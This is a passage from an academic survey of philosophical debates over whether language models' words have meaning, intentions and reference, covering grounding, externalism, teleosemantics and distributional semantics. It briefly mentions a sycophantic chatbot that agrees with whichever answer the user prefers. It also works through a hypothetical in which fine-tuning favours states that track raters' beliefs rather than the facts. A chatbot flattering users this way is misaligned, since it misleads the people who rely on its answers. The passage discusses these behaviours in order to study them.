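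This example is only partial evidence, because the doctor did intend to talk about whoever was in that room. Slips of the tongue are harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye to explain. Someone in a quiz wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake. Her answer is false, and she loses the point. Yet no thought about rats led her to speak, so by Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of intention, she did not intend to talk about rats. If the word "rats" needed that intention to have a meaning, her answer would be meaningless rather than false.

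They could reply that she is still an English speaker who intends to speak English, and that a slip gets its meaning from that general intention. No slip of the tongue could rule this out, because people who make slips usually mean what they say. But this is weaker than their original claim, because the cases of the bat and of Malik were supposed to show that a particular intention has to settle each uncertain word.

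Stone and Stojnić also explain why Sita's intention seemed to matter. Psychologists who study speech production describe a mental dictionary with a separate entry for each word, even when two words sound alike. A thought activates several related entries, and the most active one is selected. Stone and Stojnić argue that the selected entry determines which word a speaker has produced, whatever she intended. Usually it is the word she wanted, so this explanation agrees with the one based on intention about Sita, who selected the animal word. The two disagree about slips, where the wrong entry is selected, and there the dictionary explanation does better.

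There can be a fact about which meaning of "bat" an LLM has selected, even if the model intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an LLM represents "bat" with the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only of the vector that enters the network, before attention adjusts it to the context. Stone and Stojnić describe how training would separate the two meanings of "racket". Training lowers the network's loss by moving the vector one way near "tennis" and "serve", and another way near "din" and "banging". They cite work from 2019 and 2021 which found that models encode such differences between word senses.

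A related complaint is that tokens are often fragments of words, so a network receives no information about which units are meaningful. But listeners also have to infer where words begin, since "I want a racket" and "I wanna rack it" can sound the same.

Context-sensitive words are more difficult. Stone and Stojnić argue that rules of language fix what a pronoun refers to, based on how one clause relates to the next. Their best evidence is a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler, "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers think the speaker has mistakenly called Reagan "her", and they still think so even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. If the speaker's intention fixed the reference, the explanation should change their minds.

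But the rules often leave a choice. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things done to him. Stone and Stojnić treat these as two structures, each of which fixes what the pronoun refers to. Something must still determine which structure a speaker has produced. For "racket", they can point to evidence about the insides of models, but they offer none for structures like these. The sentence about the red glasses therefore remains a problem for them when nothing else in the text decides between the readings. At worst, though, this shows that the sentence is ambiguous.

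Their approach also gives a different account of "Marion Starlight", the name GPT-4 invented for a figure who seems to be Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald thought the model might have to intend the name to refer to him. Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend playing the same game who tries to describe Paul Barras, another politician of the French Revolution, but gets her facts wrong and gives a description that fits Robespierre. They judge that her text is about Robespierre, even though she had Barras in mind. If they are right, GPT-4's success at the game is weaker evidence of an intention than it seemed.

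### Following a convention without intending to

Even if intentions aren't needed for each use of a word, they may have been needed to start the language. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, takes this point from the philosopher Emma Borg. Perhaps a word got its meaning because people once intended to use it in a certain way and others followed them. That would explain how the convention arose, but not what is required to follow it now.

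Grindrod thinks philosophers have been applying the wrong kind of theory to LLMs. Some theories explain how a mental state comes to be about something, and he doubts that a network trained only to predict words meets their conditions. Others explain how words and sentences come to have meaning, and these allow a speaker to rely on a language that already exists. He tries out two of these theories on LLMs.

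The first comes from Gareth Evans, who distinguished the producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Aristotle's friends were producers of the practice of calling him "Aristotle", because they could recognise him and add to what people knew about him. Everyone alive today is a consumer who has picked up the name along with information from other people. Grindrod argues that LLMs are consumers of every name they use. This requires him to drop Evans's condition that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice, which Evans wanted mainly to deal with names that several people share. Grindrod suggests that later conversation might settle who a name refers to, and he admits that much remains to be done on words like "that". Besides the speaker's intention, the usual ways to settle what such words refer to include pointing, tone of voice and what everyone present can see, but a chatbot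 in a text window has little access to any of them.

His second theory, Ruth Millikan's, is that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and that this history gives the word a function. A particular use can have the function without performing it, as a sentence can have the function of producing a true belief even if nobody believes it. No thought has to accompany the word, because its history plays the role that Hattiangadi and Schoubye reserved for intention. The ant's trail has no such function because its shape is a coincidence, whereas an LLM writes "bat" because of how people have used "bat".

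Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating things that people often run together. Besides distinguishing conventional meaning from what a speaker wants to get across, he borrows three kinds of act from J. L. Austin:

- In a *phatic* act, someone utters words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, as long as he had some grasp of which word was the noun and which was the verb.
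- In a *locutionary* act, she also knows what the words mean, namely that the dog barks.
- In an *illocutionary* act, she commits herself to it, for instance by claiming that the dog barks. An actor who speaks the line on stage does not.

Someone who says the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without understanding it has still said something true if the dog is barking. So Green thinks it is a fallacy to argue that because a machine has no communicative intent, its words have no conventional meaning. He accuses Bender, Gebru and colleagues of making this mistake in the "stochastic parrots" paper. LLMs are clearly sensitive to grammar, so in his view they perform phatic acts, which means they produce words as part of a language, and those words keep their usual meanings. If the training data use "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, the name in the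 output may simply be ambiguous. He doesn't think this would make it meaningless, since people are sometimes ambiguous without knowing it.

He is right about the fallacy. Whether grammar is enough for meaning is less clear, and an example of Grindrod's suggests it isn't. In the example, a model is trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would learn the grammar and produce well-formed sentences, but they would mean nothing, because they had no meaning to inherit. An LLM's English differs from this only in where its words came from, so if Green's conclusion is true, the history of the words has to be a large part of the reason.

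Stone and Stojnić rely on history too, and compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program's outputs count as chess moves although it doesn't intend to follow the rules of chess. The comparison is persuasive about whether a chatbot's output is an English sentence, but less persuasive about whether the sentence is about Madrid, since a chess move doesn't have to be about anything.

### Might chatbots have intentions after all?

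All these replies allow that LLMs intend nothing. If LLMs do have intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument fails at its second premise, whether or not the first is true. Whether they do depends largely on the kind of intention meant. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, warns that even if LLMs lack Grice's communicative intentions, it doesn't follow that they have no goals or that their words aren't about anything. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" probably doesn't have Grice's complicated intentions either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument needs only a simpler kind, in which a thought about bats leads to the word "bat".

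They give several reasons for thinking that LLMs lack even this. The same sort of network can process proteins or brain scans, so an LLM cannot tell that its vectors stand for language. It is trained only to predict, so any beliefs it has are about which tokens go together. It also picks each token partly at random, whereas Sita chooses among different ways of expressing the same thought.

The argument about proteins would also imply, wrongly, that a brain can't represent sounds, because the nerves from the eye and the ear carry the same kind of pulses. The argument from training repeats the redescription fallacy. A developer can remove the randomness by having the program always take the most likely token, and it would be odd if that setting gave the sentences meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger argument when they say that a model may give inconsistent answers to the same question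 on different occasions, because this casts doubt on whether any settled thought lies behind the answers.

Stone and Stojnić have a different reason for doubting that chatbots have communicative intentions. Fine-tuning rewards texts that people rate highly, and nothing guarantees that it will favour texts conveying any particular proposition. A sycophantic chatbot, for example, may agree with whichever answer the user prefers. An intention also normally commits a person to a course of action and limits what she considers next, and it isn't clear that a chatbot makes such commitments. This argument is better than the one about prediction because it is partly about how chatbots behave. But it too relies heavily on what training rewards, which doesn't settle what goes on in the trained network.

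The evidence that models have intentions comes mainly from what they do when they pursue a goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein first apply the interpretationist test, which is how well beliefs, desires and intentions explain a model's behaviour. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the recipient. Coding agents are better evidence because they break a large task into parts, write a plan, run tests and change course when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes an error is in a certain file and intends to fix it.

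Goldstein and Levinstein list some complications: users set the agent's goals, each session may start without any memory of the last, and the agent's tendencies come from a patchwork of pretraining, fine-tuning and instructions. The first two don't seem decisive. An employee can intend to finish a report that she would never have thought of writing, and a man with severe amnesia can intend to make a cup of tea. The third is more worrying, because an agent with such mixed origins may have no consistent set of goals.

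They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. A small change in a prompt's wording can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. One response is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing a poem doesn't care about chess. Another is that the model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, which produces the varied behaviour. This would explain Guinzburg's conversation rather well, but it would also mean that what a chatbot writes is a poor guide to what it believes.

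Researchers can measure how unstable models are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that it isn't necessarily useful to view early LLMs as having beliefs, but that highly capable ones are coherent enough that ascribing beliefs to them predicts their behaviour well. The paper doesn't try to settle whether these are beliefs in the full sense, and a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that they are. For an interpretationist, though, having beliefs is mostly a matter of this kind of predictive success. Since she ascribes beliefs and desires together, the results also make it more plausible for her that models have intentions.

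Goldstein and Levinstein also consider representationalism, which requires internal states that are about things and play the right part in producing behaviour. They think LLMs have internal states that are about things, but they leave open whether LLMs have beliefs or desires, because nobody yet knows whether those states guide behaviour steadily enough to count as either.

An agent that fixes a file may still have no intention about what its words mean, but its actions can sometimes be evidence that it does. If it writes "I'll close the window" and then closes a browser window, it has given the same evidence a person would of which kind of window it was writing about. An interpretationist may need little more to say that it intended "window" in that sense. A representationalist such as Fodor would first want to find the state inside the network that led to both the word and the action.

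## Can a language model's words refer to things in the world?

Even if nobody ever finds a state like that, "Madrid" in a chatbot's answer might still refer to Madrid. On the externalist view, people can refer to things they know almost nothing about, because of where they got their words. If chatbots can refer in the same way, what goes on inside them may not matter much. According to a separate argument, training can give some of a network's internal states the function of tracking facts about the world. The externalist argument concerns the words a model writes, and the argument from training mainly concerns its internal states, so someone could accept either one and reject the other.

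### What Luke said about Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) explain externalism in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with the example of a logic student called Luke. He has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The sentence is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke texts a friend that Peano proved it, he seems to have said something false about Peano. But if a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke would have said something true about Gödel.

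On Saul Kripke's account, Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because a chain of speakers leads back from Luke to whoever first gave Peano the name. Luke doesn't need a true belief that picks Peano out, even a safer one such as that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen borrow Kripke's argument for this. Suppose that people at the time called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and that the names "Peano" and "Gödel" came later. The safer belief would then be false too, but Luke would still be talking about Peano.

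The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about general words. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both believe the same things about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because the two communities have been using it for different liquids. Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false, so "beech" must refer to beeches even when she uses it. She relies on experts to know which trees those are.

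Suppose a language model trains on the sentence that Luke read and then writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The usual objection is that the model has received only form, and form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms it received have a history, which can fix what the words refer to even if the model can't discover it, just as Luke couldn't discover it from his one sentence.

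This contradicts Bender and Koller less than it seems to. They asked whether a system could *learn* what words stand for, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the system's words stand for things. If externalism applies to the octopus on the cable, he could write "coconut" to A and the word would refer to coconuts, even though he had no idea what a coconut is. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

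The philosopher Steffen Koch makes a similar argument from Kripke. He argues that an LLM can inherit the reference of both proper names and "paradigm terms" from its training data. Paradigm terms are words such as "gold" that people can introduce by pointing at samples.

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy, who reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, accept the conclusion for a narrow class of expressions like "Peano" but warn against extending it to the rest of language. Nobody introduced "although" or "deserve" by pointing at a sample, for example. Even "book" is hard to fit, because a book can weigh a kilo and take ten years to write, and no single object seems to do both. Internalists in linguistics, many of them following Noam Chomsky, use words like these to argue that meaning depends on how speakers think of things. An externalist can answer that "beech" is an ordinary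 noun and fits the theory well. But a sentence needs more than nouns, and even if a chatbot's words "Madrid" and "Spain" inherit their reference, that doesn't yet explain how its sentence could mean that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

### What it takes to join in

If ants happen to leave a trail that spells out a sentence containing Peano's name, they haven't said anything about Peano, because they don't belong to a community that uses his name. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore think the important question is whether a language model belongs to such a community. They don't claim to settle this, but they note that chatbots converse much as members do, which is some evidence that chatbots are members too.

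Membership in a linguistic community might require drawing the right inferences. Someone who can't pick out an elm still knows that elms are trees, and a person who didn't know even that would hardly be using the word. Mandelkern and Linzen expect models to meet this requirement easily, because models are best at connections between words.

The requirement of an intention is harder. Hattiangadi and Schoubye used Kripke's example of an aardvark named Napoleon to argue that a speaker keeps a name's old reference only if she intends to. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two versions of this idea. The demanding version requires Luke to intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, but his own case refutes that requirement. The more modest version requires him to intend the name to refer to whoever it refers to in his community. Even a small child can have this intention implicitly, without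 thinking about communities or reference.

They leave open whether a model can have the modest kind of intention, and warn against demanding more of models than of children. The warning is fair, but we have evidence of a child's intentions apart from her words, since she also points, reaches for things and gets cross when her mother brings the wrong toy. With a text-only model, the words are nearly all the evidence we have.

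The modest version may also be unnecessary. Lederman and Mahowald don't count LLMs as members of our speech communities, but think that the models' words refer anyway, because their output depends on the intelligibility of their training text. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could be right. They also mention Patrick Butlin's view that externalism works for chatbots but not for plain language models. They concede that a model might belong to many communities at once, because so many different people wrote its training data. That could leave it unclear which of several things some of its words refer to, though they think the same happens to people on a smaller scale.

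Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. He has a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to use it much as other people would. When he writes "Get me out of here!", or repeats Luke's mistake about Peano, most people would say that his words refer. This is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy has a human brain, which is probably why we find it natural to credit him with intentions. A sceptic can accept that Izzy's words refer and still deny that a model's do, because a model doesn't have a human brain.

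### A credit score of 550

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to a system that doesn't write sentences. In their example, Lucie applies for a mortgage, and her bank rejects her because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of *her creditworthiness*. The bank shows her a diagram of ten layers with 128 artificial neurons in each, joined by about 150,000 connections, but it doesn't help. When she asks what one neuron's output of 13,483 means, the bank insists that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

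The bank gives a better explanation when it describes the training. Programmers took millions of old applications that human assessors had scored, and adjusted the network until its scores were close to the assessors'. With different data, the same starting network might have ended up predicting people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever think the meaning of SmartCredit's outputs depends on this kind of history.

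They also think that philosophers have built externalist theories too closely around human beings. Kripke's story, for example, begins with someone naming a thing, and nothing in SmartCredit's training looks much like that. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose to remove the human details and ask what more general relation naming is an example of. They suggest choosing whichever of the resulting theories would give the people who interpret these systems the most knowledge. Mandelkern and Linzen think this revision is unnecessary, because they find the standard theories plausible for language models without changes. Anyone looking for original meaning may also be uneasy about letting the benefit to human interpreters decide which theory is right.

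Nobody had used "550" to talk about Lucie before SmartCredit produced it, so the number can't simply get its meaning from earlier use. Its connection to her finances has to come from the training. But the programmers rewarded SmartCredit for agreeing with the old assessors, so 550 could mean either that Lucie is unlikely to repay a loan or that an assessor would have thought so. The same difficulty arises for chatbots, and it is probably the most serious one for the argument from training.

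### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière make that argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they first posted in 2023 and published in final form in February 2026. They ask whether a network's vectors can be about things in the world independently of how anyone interprets them. People who discuss this use "grounding" in at least five senses, which come apart even for a word as simple as "dog":

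- *Referential grounding* connects the word, or a state inside a system, to dogs.
- *Sensorimotor grounding* connects it to other states in the same system that come from the senses or control movement, such as an image of a dog.
- *Relational grounding* connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers do when they make sure that they are using the word in the same way.
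- *Epistemic grounding* connects it to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding addresses Harnad's problem. Linking "dog" to "furry", or to a database entry, connects it to another representation and leaves open what connects that representation to the world. Two speakers who coordinate their use of "dog" must already have something to coordinate. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* (2026) agrees that only referential grounding matters to the vector grounding problem, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

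Sensorimotor grounding, which was Harnad's own solution, is the surprising omission. An early version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* challenges it with an imaginary network trained on recordings of everything people see, hear, feel and do over a lifetime. The network learns to predict the next moment of a recording, much as an LLM predicts the next token. It would connect "dog" with barking, fur and the effort of holding a lead. But it would still be predicting records of people's encounters with dogs, without any direct contact with dogs itself.

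One could object that a brain receives only nerve signals too. That seems right, and it helps Coelho Mollo and Millière's case. If a brain's states are about dogs and the imaginary network's states might not be, the richness of the signals can't fully explain the difference. They look for the rest of the explanation in what the states are for.

### Giving a state a job

Their account comes from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories in which what a state represents depends on its function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but biologists say their function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals with hearts survive. Goldstein and Levinstein apply the idea to toads. Small, dark, moving objects reliably cause a certain perceptual state in toads. Toads with this state caught more flies, which helps explain why toads have it now, so the state represents small, dark, moving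 objects.

For a state to have referential grounding, Coelho Mollo and Millière require two things:

1. The state carries information about something in the world. Roughly, an observer who knew the state could make a better guess about that thing.
2. The system has the state, or uses it as it does, because carrying that information was useful. Evolution, learning or training must have kept it for that reason.

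The usefulness requirement is meant to allow for mistakes. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake. A toad makes a mistake when it snaps at a blowing leaf, because its internal state has a function and has failed to perform it.

An LLM can get information about the world only through people. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't regard this as a handicap in principle. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and learned about it from teachers, books and the news, but our thoughts are still about uranium. An LLM is a further link in the same sort of chain. Externalists say something similar about Luke, but for Coelho Mollo and Millière this is only half of the account.

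The other half is harder, because pretraining rewards a network for predicting tokens, not for being right about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the immediate task of predicting tokens from further functions that a network may acquire by performing it. Their clearest case is fine-tuning in which raters prefer accurate answers. Accuracy depends on the world, so this training can favour internal states that carry information about it.

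Reno, Nevada, lies west of Los Angeles, although many people would guess otherwise because Nevada is east of California. Suppose a model has two internal states that respond to claims about cities. State A is active when a claim resembles what people usually write, and state B is active when a claim fits the coordinates, directions and descriptions of journeys in the training text. Developers then fine-tune the model on 100 claims of this kind. For 90 of them, the two states are either both active or both inactive. For the other ten, including the claim about Reno, only state B correctly indicates whether the claim is true.

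A model that answers using A earns a reward 90 times in 100, and a model that answers using B earns one every time, so training strengthens B's influence on the output. B now seems to meet both requirements. It carries information about Reno's location that came from surveyors, mapmakers and travellers, and it guides the model's answers because it carries that information. If B later becomes active for the false claim that Rome lies south of New York, it misrepresents where Rome is.

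The states in this example are invented, but a model could plausibly have something like B. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that tracking truth is useful in so many contexts that we should take seriously the idea that LLMs represent whether some sentences are true. Such a state could also be wrong fairly often. Prey animals flee from many harmless shadows because a false alarm harms them less than being eaten, yet the state that makes them run still represents predators. A chatbot's hallucinations therefore don't prove that its states aren't about the world.

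It is less clear how much of a model's knowledge this could cover. Grindrod points out that a teleosemantic account needs functions directed at particular things in the world. Fine-tuning may never have included a question about some small village that the model read about in pretraining. A general state like B, which fine-tuning shaped on other places, may also cover the village, but that wouldn't show that the state that picks out *that village* has a function of its own. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept such a limit and confine the argument to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy.

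They suggest, more cautiously, two ways a model might do without fine-tuning. Text contains far more ways of describing situations than there are situations, so a network can save capacity by tracking the situations instead of memorising the descriptions. Pretraining could then favour states that do this, most plausibly in restricted subjects such as board games. A prompt might also set a temporary standard of correctness. If a user gives a few examples that pair colour words with numerical codes for the colours, then asks for the code for cyan, the model's answer can be right or wrong about cyan. Any function that its states acquire this way would disappear when the conversation ended, unlike the way people learn what words are about.

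### The truth, or what the raters think

In the Reno example, the raters never made a mistake. Suppose instead that they answer from memory and mark two of the 100 claims wrongly, including the one about Reno. A model that uses B to answer now earns a reward 98 times. If it also has a state C, which tracks what raters are likely to believe, using C will earn a reward all 100 times. Training will tend to favour C, which seems to be about what people think about Reno rather than about Reno itself.

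*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, makes a general version of this objection. It accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument and concludes that the states of a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the related worry that a model can access truths about the world only through people, who can easily distort them.

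Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters are instructed to reward accuracy, so accuracy is the standard even when a rater makes a mistake. But the weights change in response to the rewards the model received, not the ones it should have received. A teleosemanticist who explains a toad's states by the flies that toads actually caught can't easily explain a chatbot's states by what raters were instructed to reward.

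The same difficulty arises in biology, where a toad's state might represent flies, food, or small dark moving objects, because these mostly went together over the history of toads. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in a note that worries about choosing between such descriptions are misguided if we treat theories of representation as scientific explanations. That is harder to accept for the chatbot, because the choice makes a practical difference. A model that tracks the facts will give different answers from one that tracks its raters' opinions wherever the raters are wrong.

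The objection is weaker for some kinds of training than for others. When raters look up each answer, their judgments seldom depart from the facts, so a model has less to gain from tracking their opinions separately. Developers also reward models for writing programs that pass automatic tests, and the results of those tests don't depend on anyone's opinion. If a state persists because it helps to predict what a program will do, it is tracking the program rather than someone's opinion of it. So teleosemantics makes a better case that a model's states are about programs than that they are about cities.

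*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* goes on to argue that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it. Even if the objection is right, a model that tracked only what well-informed people believe about Reno could still give excellent directions.

A December 2025 paper by Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé reaches a similar view of LLMs by a different method, category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the mappings between them. The paper compares how people and LLMs get from content to a proposition that is true or false of a set of possible worlds. It concludes that LLMs *circumvent* the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. They work on content that people have already grounded, so they benefit from human grounding without having any of their own.

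Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model's links to the world depend on people, but they say this explains how its states come to have meaning and isn't a reason to deny that they have it. An heir owns a house she didn't build, and an LLM's states could likewise have meaning of their own even though it depends on people. Whether they do depends on whether they acquire a function of tracking the world. The mathematics of the mappings doesn't settle that question. Neither does the example of uranium, because a person who has only read about uranium has plenty of other thoughts that she didn't get from anyone's testimony.

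### Thermometers and identical copies

In 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière revisited the argument of *The Vector Grounding Problem* in a blog post. Wolfgang Stegemann objected in a comment that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causal links wouldn't change this. His objection doesn't refute their paper, because they require more than correlation and say explicitly that a state can be about something in a system that understands nothing. For instance, some neurons in the visual part of the brain represent edges, but nobody thinks those neurons understand edges.

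Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, made the objection harder to answer by replacing the thermometer with a controller that keeps a machine at a steady temperature or speed. Engineers tune the controller's internal states because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that the controller also has original meaning, in the thin sense in which the neurons do. That would be consistent but would make referential grounding a modest achievement. Or they could say that the controller's function comes from its engineers' purposes, so its meaning is only derived. But engineers' purposes also determine which answers a chatbot is rewarded for. The best difference they could point to is that engineers choose what a controller's states will track, whereas training produced B without anyone choosing it.

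Goldstein and Levinstein note that natural selection keeps useful random mutations, while a training algorithm directly adjusts a model's weights to reduce error. They don't think this difference disqualifies LLMs, and it is hard to see why it should. Teleosemantics requires that a state exist because it was useful, and changes made to reduce error meet that requirement at least as well as random changes that turn out to be useful.

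Søgaard raises a different problem, using two identical networks with different histories. Suppose one network got its weights from pretraining followed by fine-tuning for accuracy, and another got exactly the same weights from pretraining alone, by enormous luck. The two will respond identically to every question about Reno. But if B's function comes from fine-tuning, B is about Reno in the fine-tuned network and may be only about text in the other.

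In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a human version of this, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate walks home and starts writing articles. Davidson held that its words would mean nothing, because it had never learned them from anything. Many people find that absurd and take it as a reason to reject theories that make meaning depend on a speaker's history.

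But history can make this kind of difference. A perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money, even if no test could tell it from a real one. Still, it isn't clear what the extra fact about history explains. To predict whether a vending machine will accept a note, we only need to know the note's physical properties, and to predict what either network will write about Reno, we only need its weights. If the purpose of saying that a system's states represent things is to explain what the system does, a difference in content that never affects behaviour seems to add nothing. A teleosemanticist can reply that it explains why the fine-tuned network is reliable about cities while the other is merely lucky.

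None of this affects ordinary copies. When a company installs the same model on a thousand computers, each copy gets its weights from the original's training, so it shares the original's history.

### Images, robots and agents

On this account, what a system's training rewards matters more than what kind of input it gets. A model trained only on text could have states that are about the world, and one that also takes in images could lack them. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions. They think this task rewards CLIP for tracking patterns in images and text but not for getting anything right about the world. They say much the same about a robot that uses a finished language model to break "bring me an apple" into steps. If success or failure in fetching apples never changes the language model's weights, the robot's body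 adds nothing to what the model's states are about.

Their verdict on CLIP is debatable. They allow that training a model to predict text may sometimes favour states that track whatever produced the text. A picture of a dog and the caption "my dog" have the same source, the dog, so training CLIP to match them might favour a state that tracks dogs for the same reason. They could reply that this only works in restricted subjects like board games, but they would then have to explain why photographs are worse evidence about dogs than lists of moves are about a board.

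By 2026, many of these systems had changed. In a post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière count newer robot models as much better candidates for grounding, because their training links what the robot sees and does to whether it succeeds. They also consider an agent that keeps a note that a file contains an error and acts on it an hour later, and ask what, if anything, represents the error. It could be the language model, the part of the system that plans, or the whole loop as it runs over time. They suggest that different components may get their contents from different histories, and that a theory made for animals may not fit these systems.

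They also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have contents that match no human concept. Training data come from people, but the pressures of prediction and reward differ from those that shaped human thought, and may lead a network to divide up the world in other ways. In the Reno example, we assumed that a state must track either the facts or the raters' opinions. A real network might instead have a state that responds to claims that are true, fairly widely believed and easy to look up, because such claims earned rewards. That state could be about the world, but not about truth, opinion or anything else English has a word for.

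## Could the relations between words be enough for meaning?

The theories of reference discussed so far connect each word or internal state separately to what it refers to, through a chain of speakers or a history of training. Other writers start from the relations between words. Some hold that these relations make up most of meaning, so a system could have meanings while referring to little or nothing. Others make the stronger claim that the relations form a pattern distinctive enough to match words with things, and most of the experiments bear on this claim.

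### The company words keep

Both views rely on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* describes it as the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Suppose someone counts how often three words appear near "purr", "milk" and "road" in a collection of text (the counts are invented).

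| | Near "purr" | Near "milk" | Near "road" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| kitten | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| truck | 0 | 30 | 40 |

Each row is a vector, and we can compare two vectors by calculating their cosine similarity. We multiply their numbers column by column, add the results, and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 90 for "cat", 7 for "kitten" and 50 for "truck". The cosine similarity of "cat" and "kitten" is therefore (480 + 120 + 20) / (90 × 7), or 0.98. It is 0.36 for "cat" and "truck", mostly because both words appear near "milk", and 0.49 for "kitten" and "truck". With counts like these, the similarity is 1 when two words are spread across the contexts in the same proportions and 0 when they share no contexts. It isn't affected by how much more common "cat" is than "kitten".

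An LLM's vectors come from training, not counting, but researchers compare them in the same way.

Cosine similarity measures how interchangeable two words are, which is only part of what they mean. "Hot" and "cold" both fit after "the soup is too", so they tend to score as similar even though they are opposites. The measure is also the same in both directions, so it can't represent the fact that "kitten" implies "cat" but not the reverse. An account of meaning based on relations between words therefore needs other relations too.

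### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that Bender and Koller assumed, without showing, that reference is the key to meaning. The word "justice" means something although nobody can point at justice, and so does "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists. People can even reason about the king of San Francisco, who doesn't exist, and infer that he would presumably live in the Presidio.

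They also think reference explains little of the meaning of many words that do stand for ordinary objects. A country could make its postage stamps out of glass, make them bigger than a house, or sell them entirely online. People would recognise all of these as stamps, even if they had never considered such stamps before, because they know that a stamp is roughly what you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. On this view, known as conceptual-role theory, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Someone with no idea what forces or masses ultimately are can still mean something by "force equals mass times acceleration".

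*Agentic Large Language Models* illustrates the same view with "justice", "prime number" and "quark". "Prime number" may be the strongest example. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A person who knows this can work out that 91 isn't prime, because it is 7 times 13, and it's hard to think of anything that perception would add.

But these examples show only that a word can have meaning without standing for a thing, not that a whole vocabulary can. Harnad would have agreed about "justice", since he thought most words could get their meanings from other words if some words were grounded. The role of "postage stamp" also depends on its links to paying, sticking and posting, which people do as well as talk about. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* argues that even a theory that bases meaning on inferences needs some interaction with the world,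 such as pointing at a cat and saying "this is a cat".

Piantadosi and Hill partly agree. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not others, and they expect that a machine with humanlike perception and agency would have the richest understanding. They disagree with Bender and Koller about whether a system without reference has less meaning or none. They point out that "water" already meant something before anyone knew about H₂O, and that chemistry only enriched the concept. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for LLMs, because people who knew no chemistry could still drink water and point at it.

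Piantadosi and Hill say that whether prediction teaches a network these roles is an empirical question, which nobody can answer from the training data or the architecture alone. People's concepts shape what they write, so a learner might work back from the text to the concepts, much as physicists worked back from the moon's motion to gravity. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It never received zinc ions as data, yet it often leaves a place for one and arranges the surrounding parts of the protein correctly. This is good evidence that a network can pick up on hidden causes, though it doesn't show that the network's states refer to them.

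### A dictionary from two unrelated libraries

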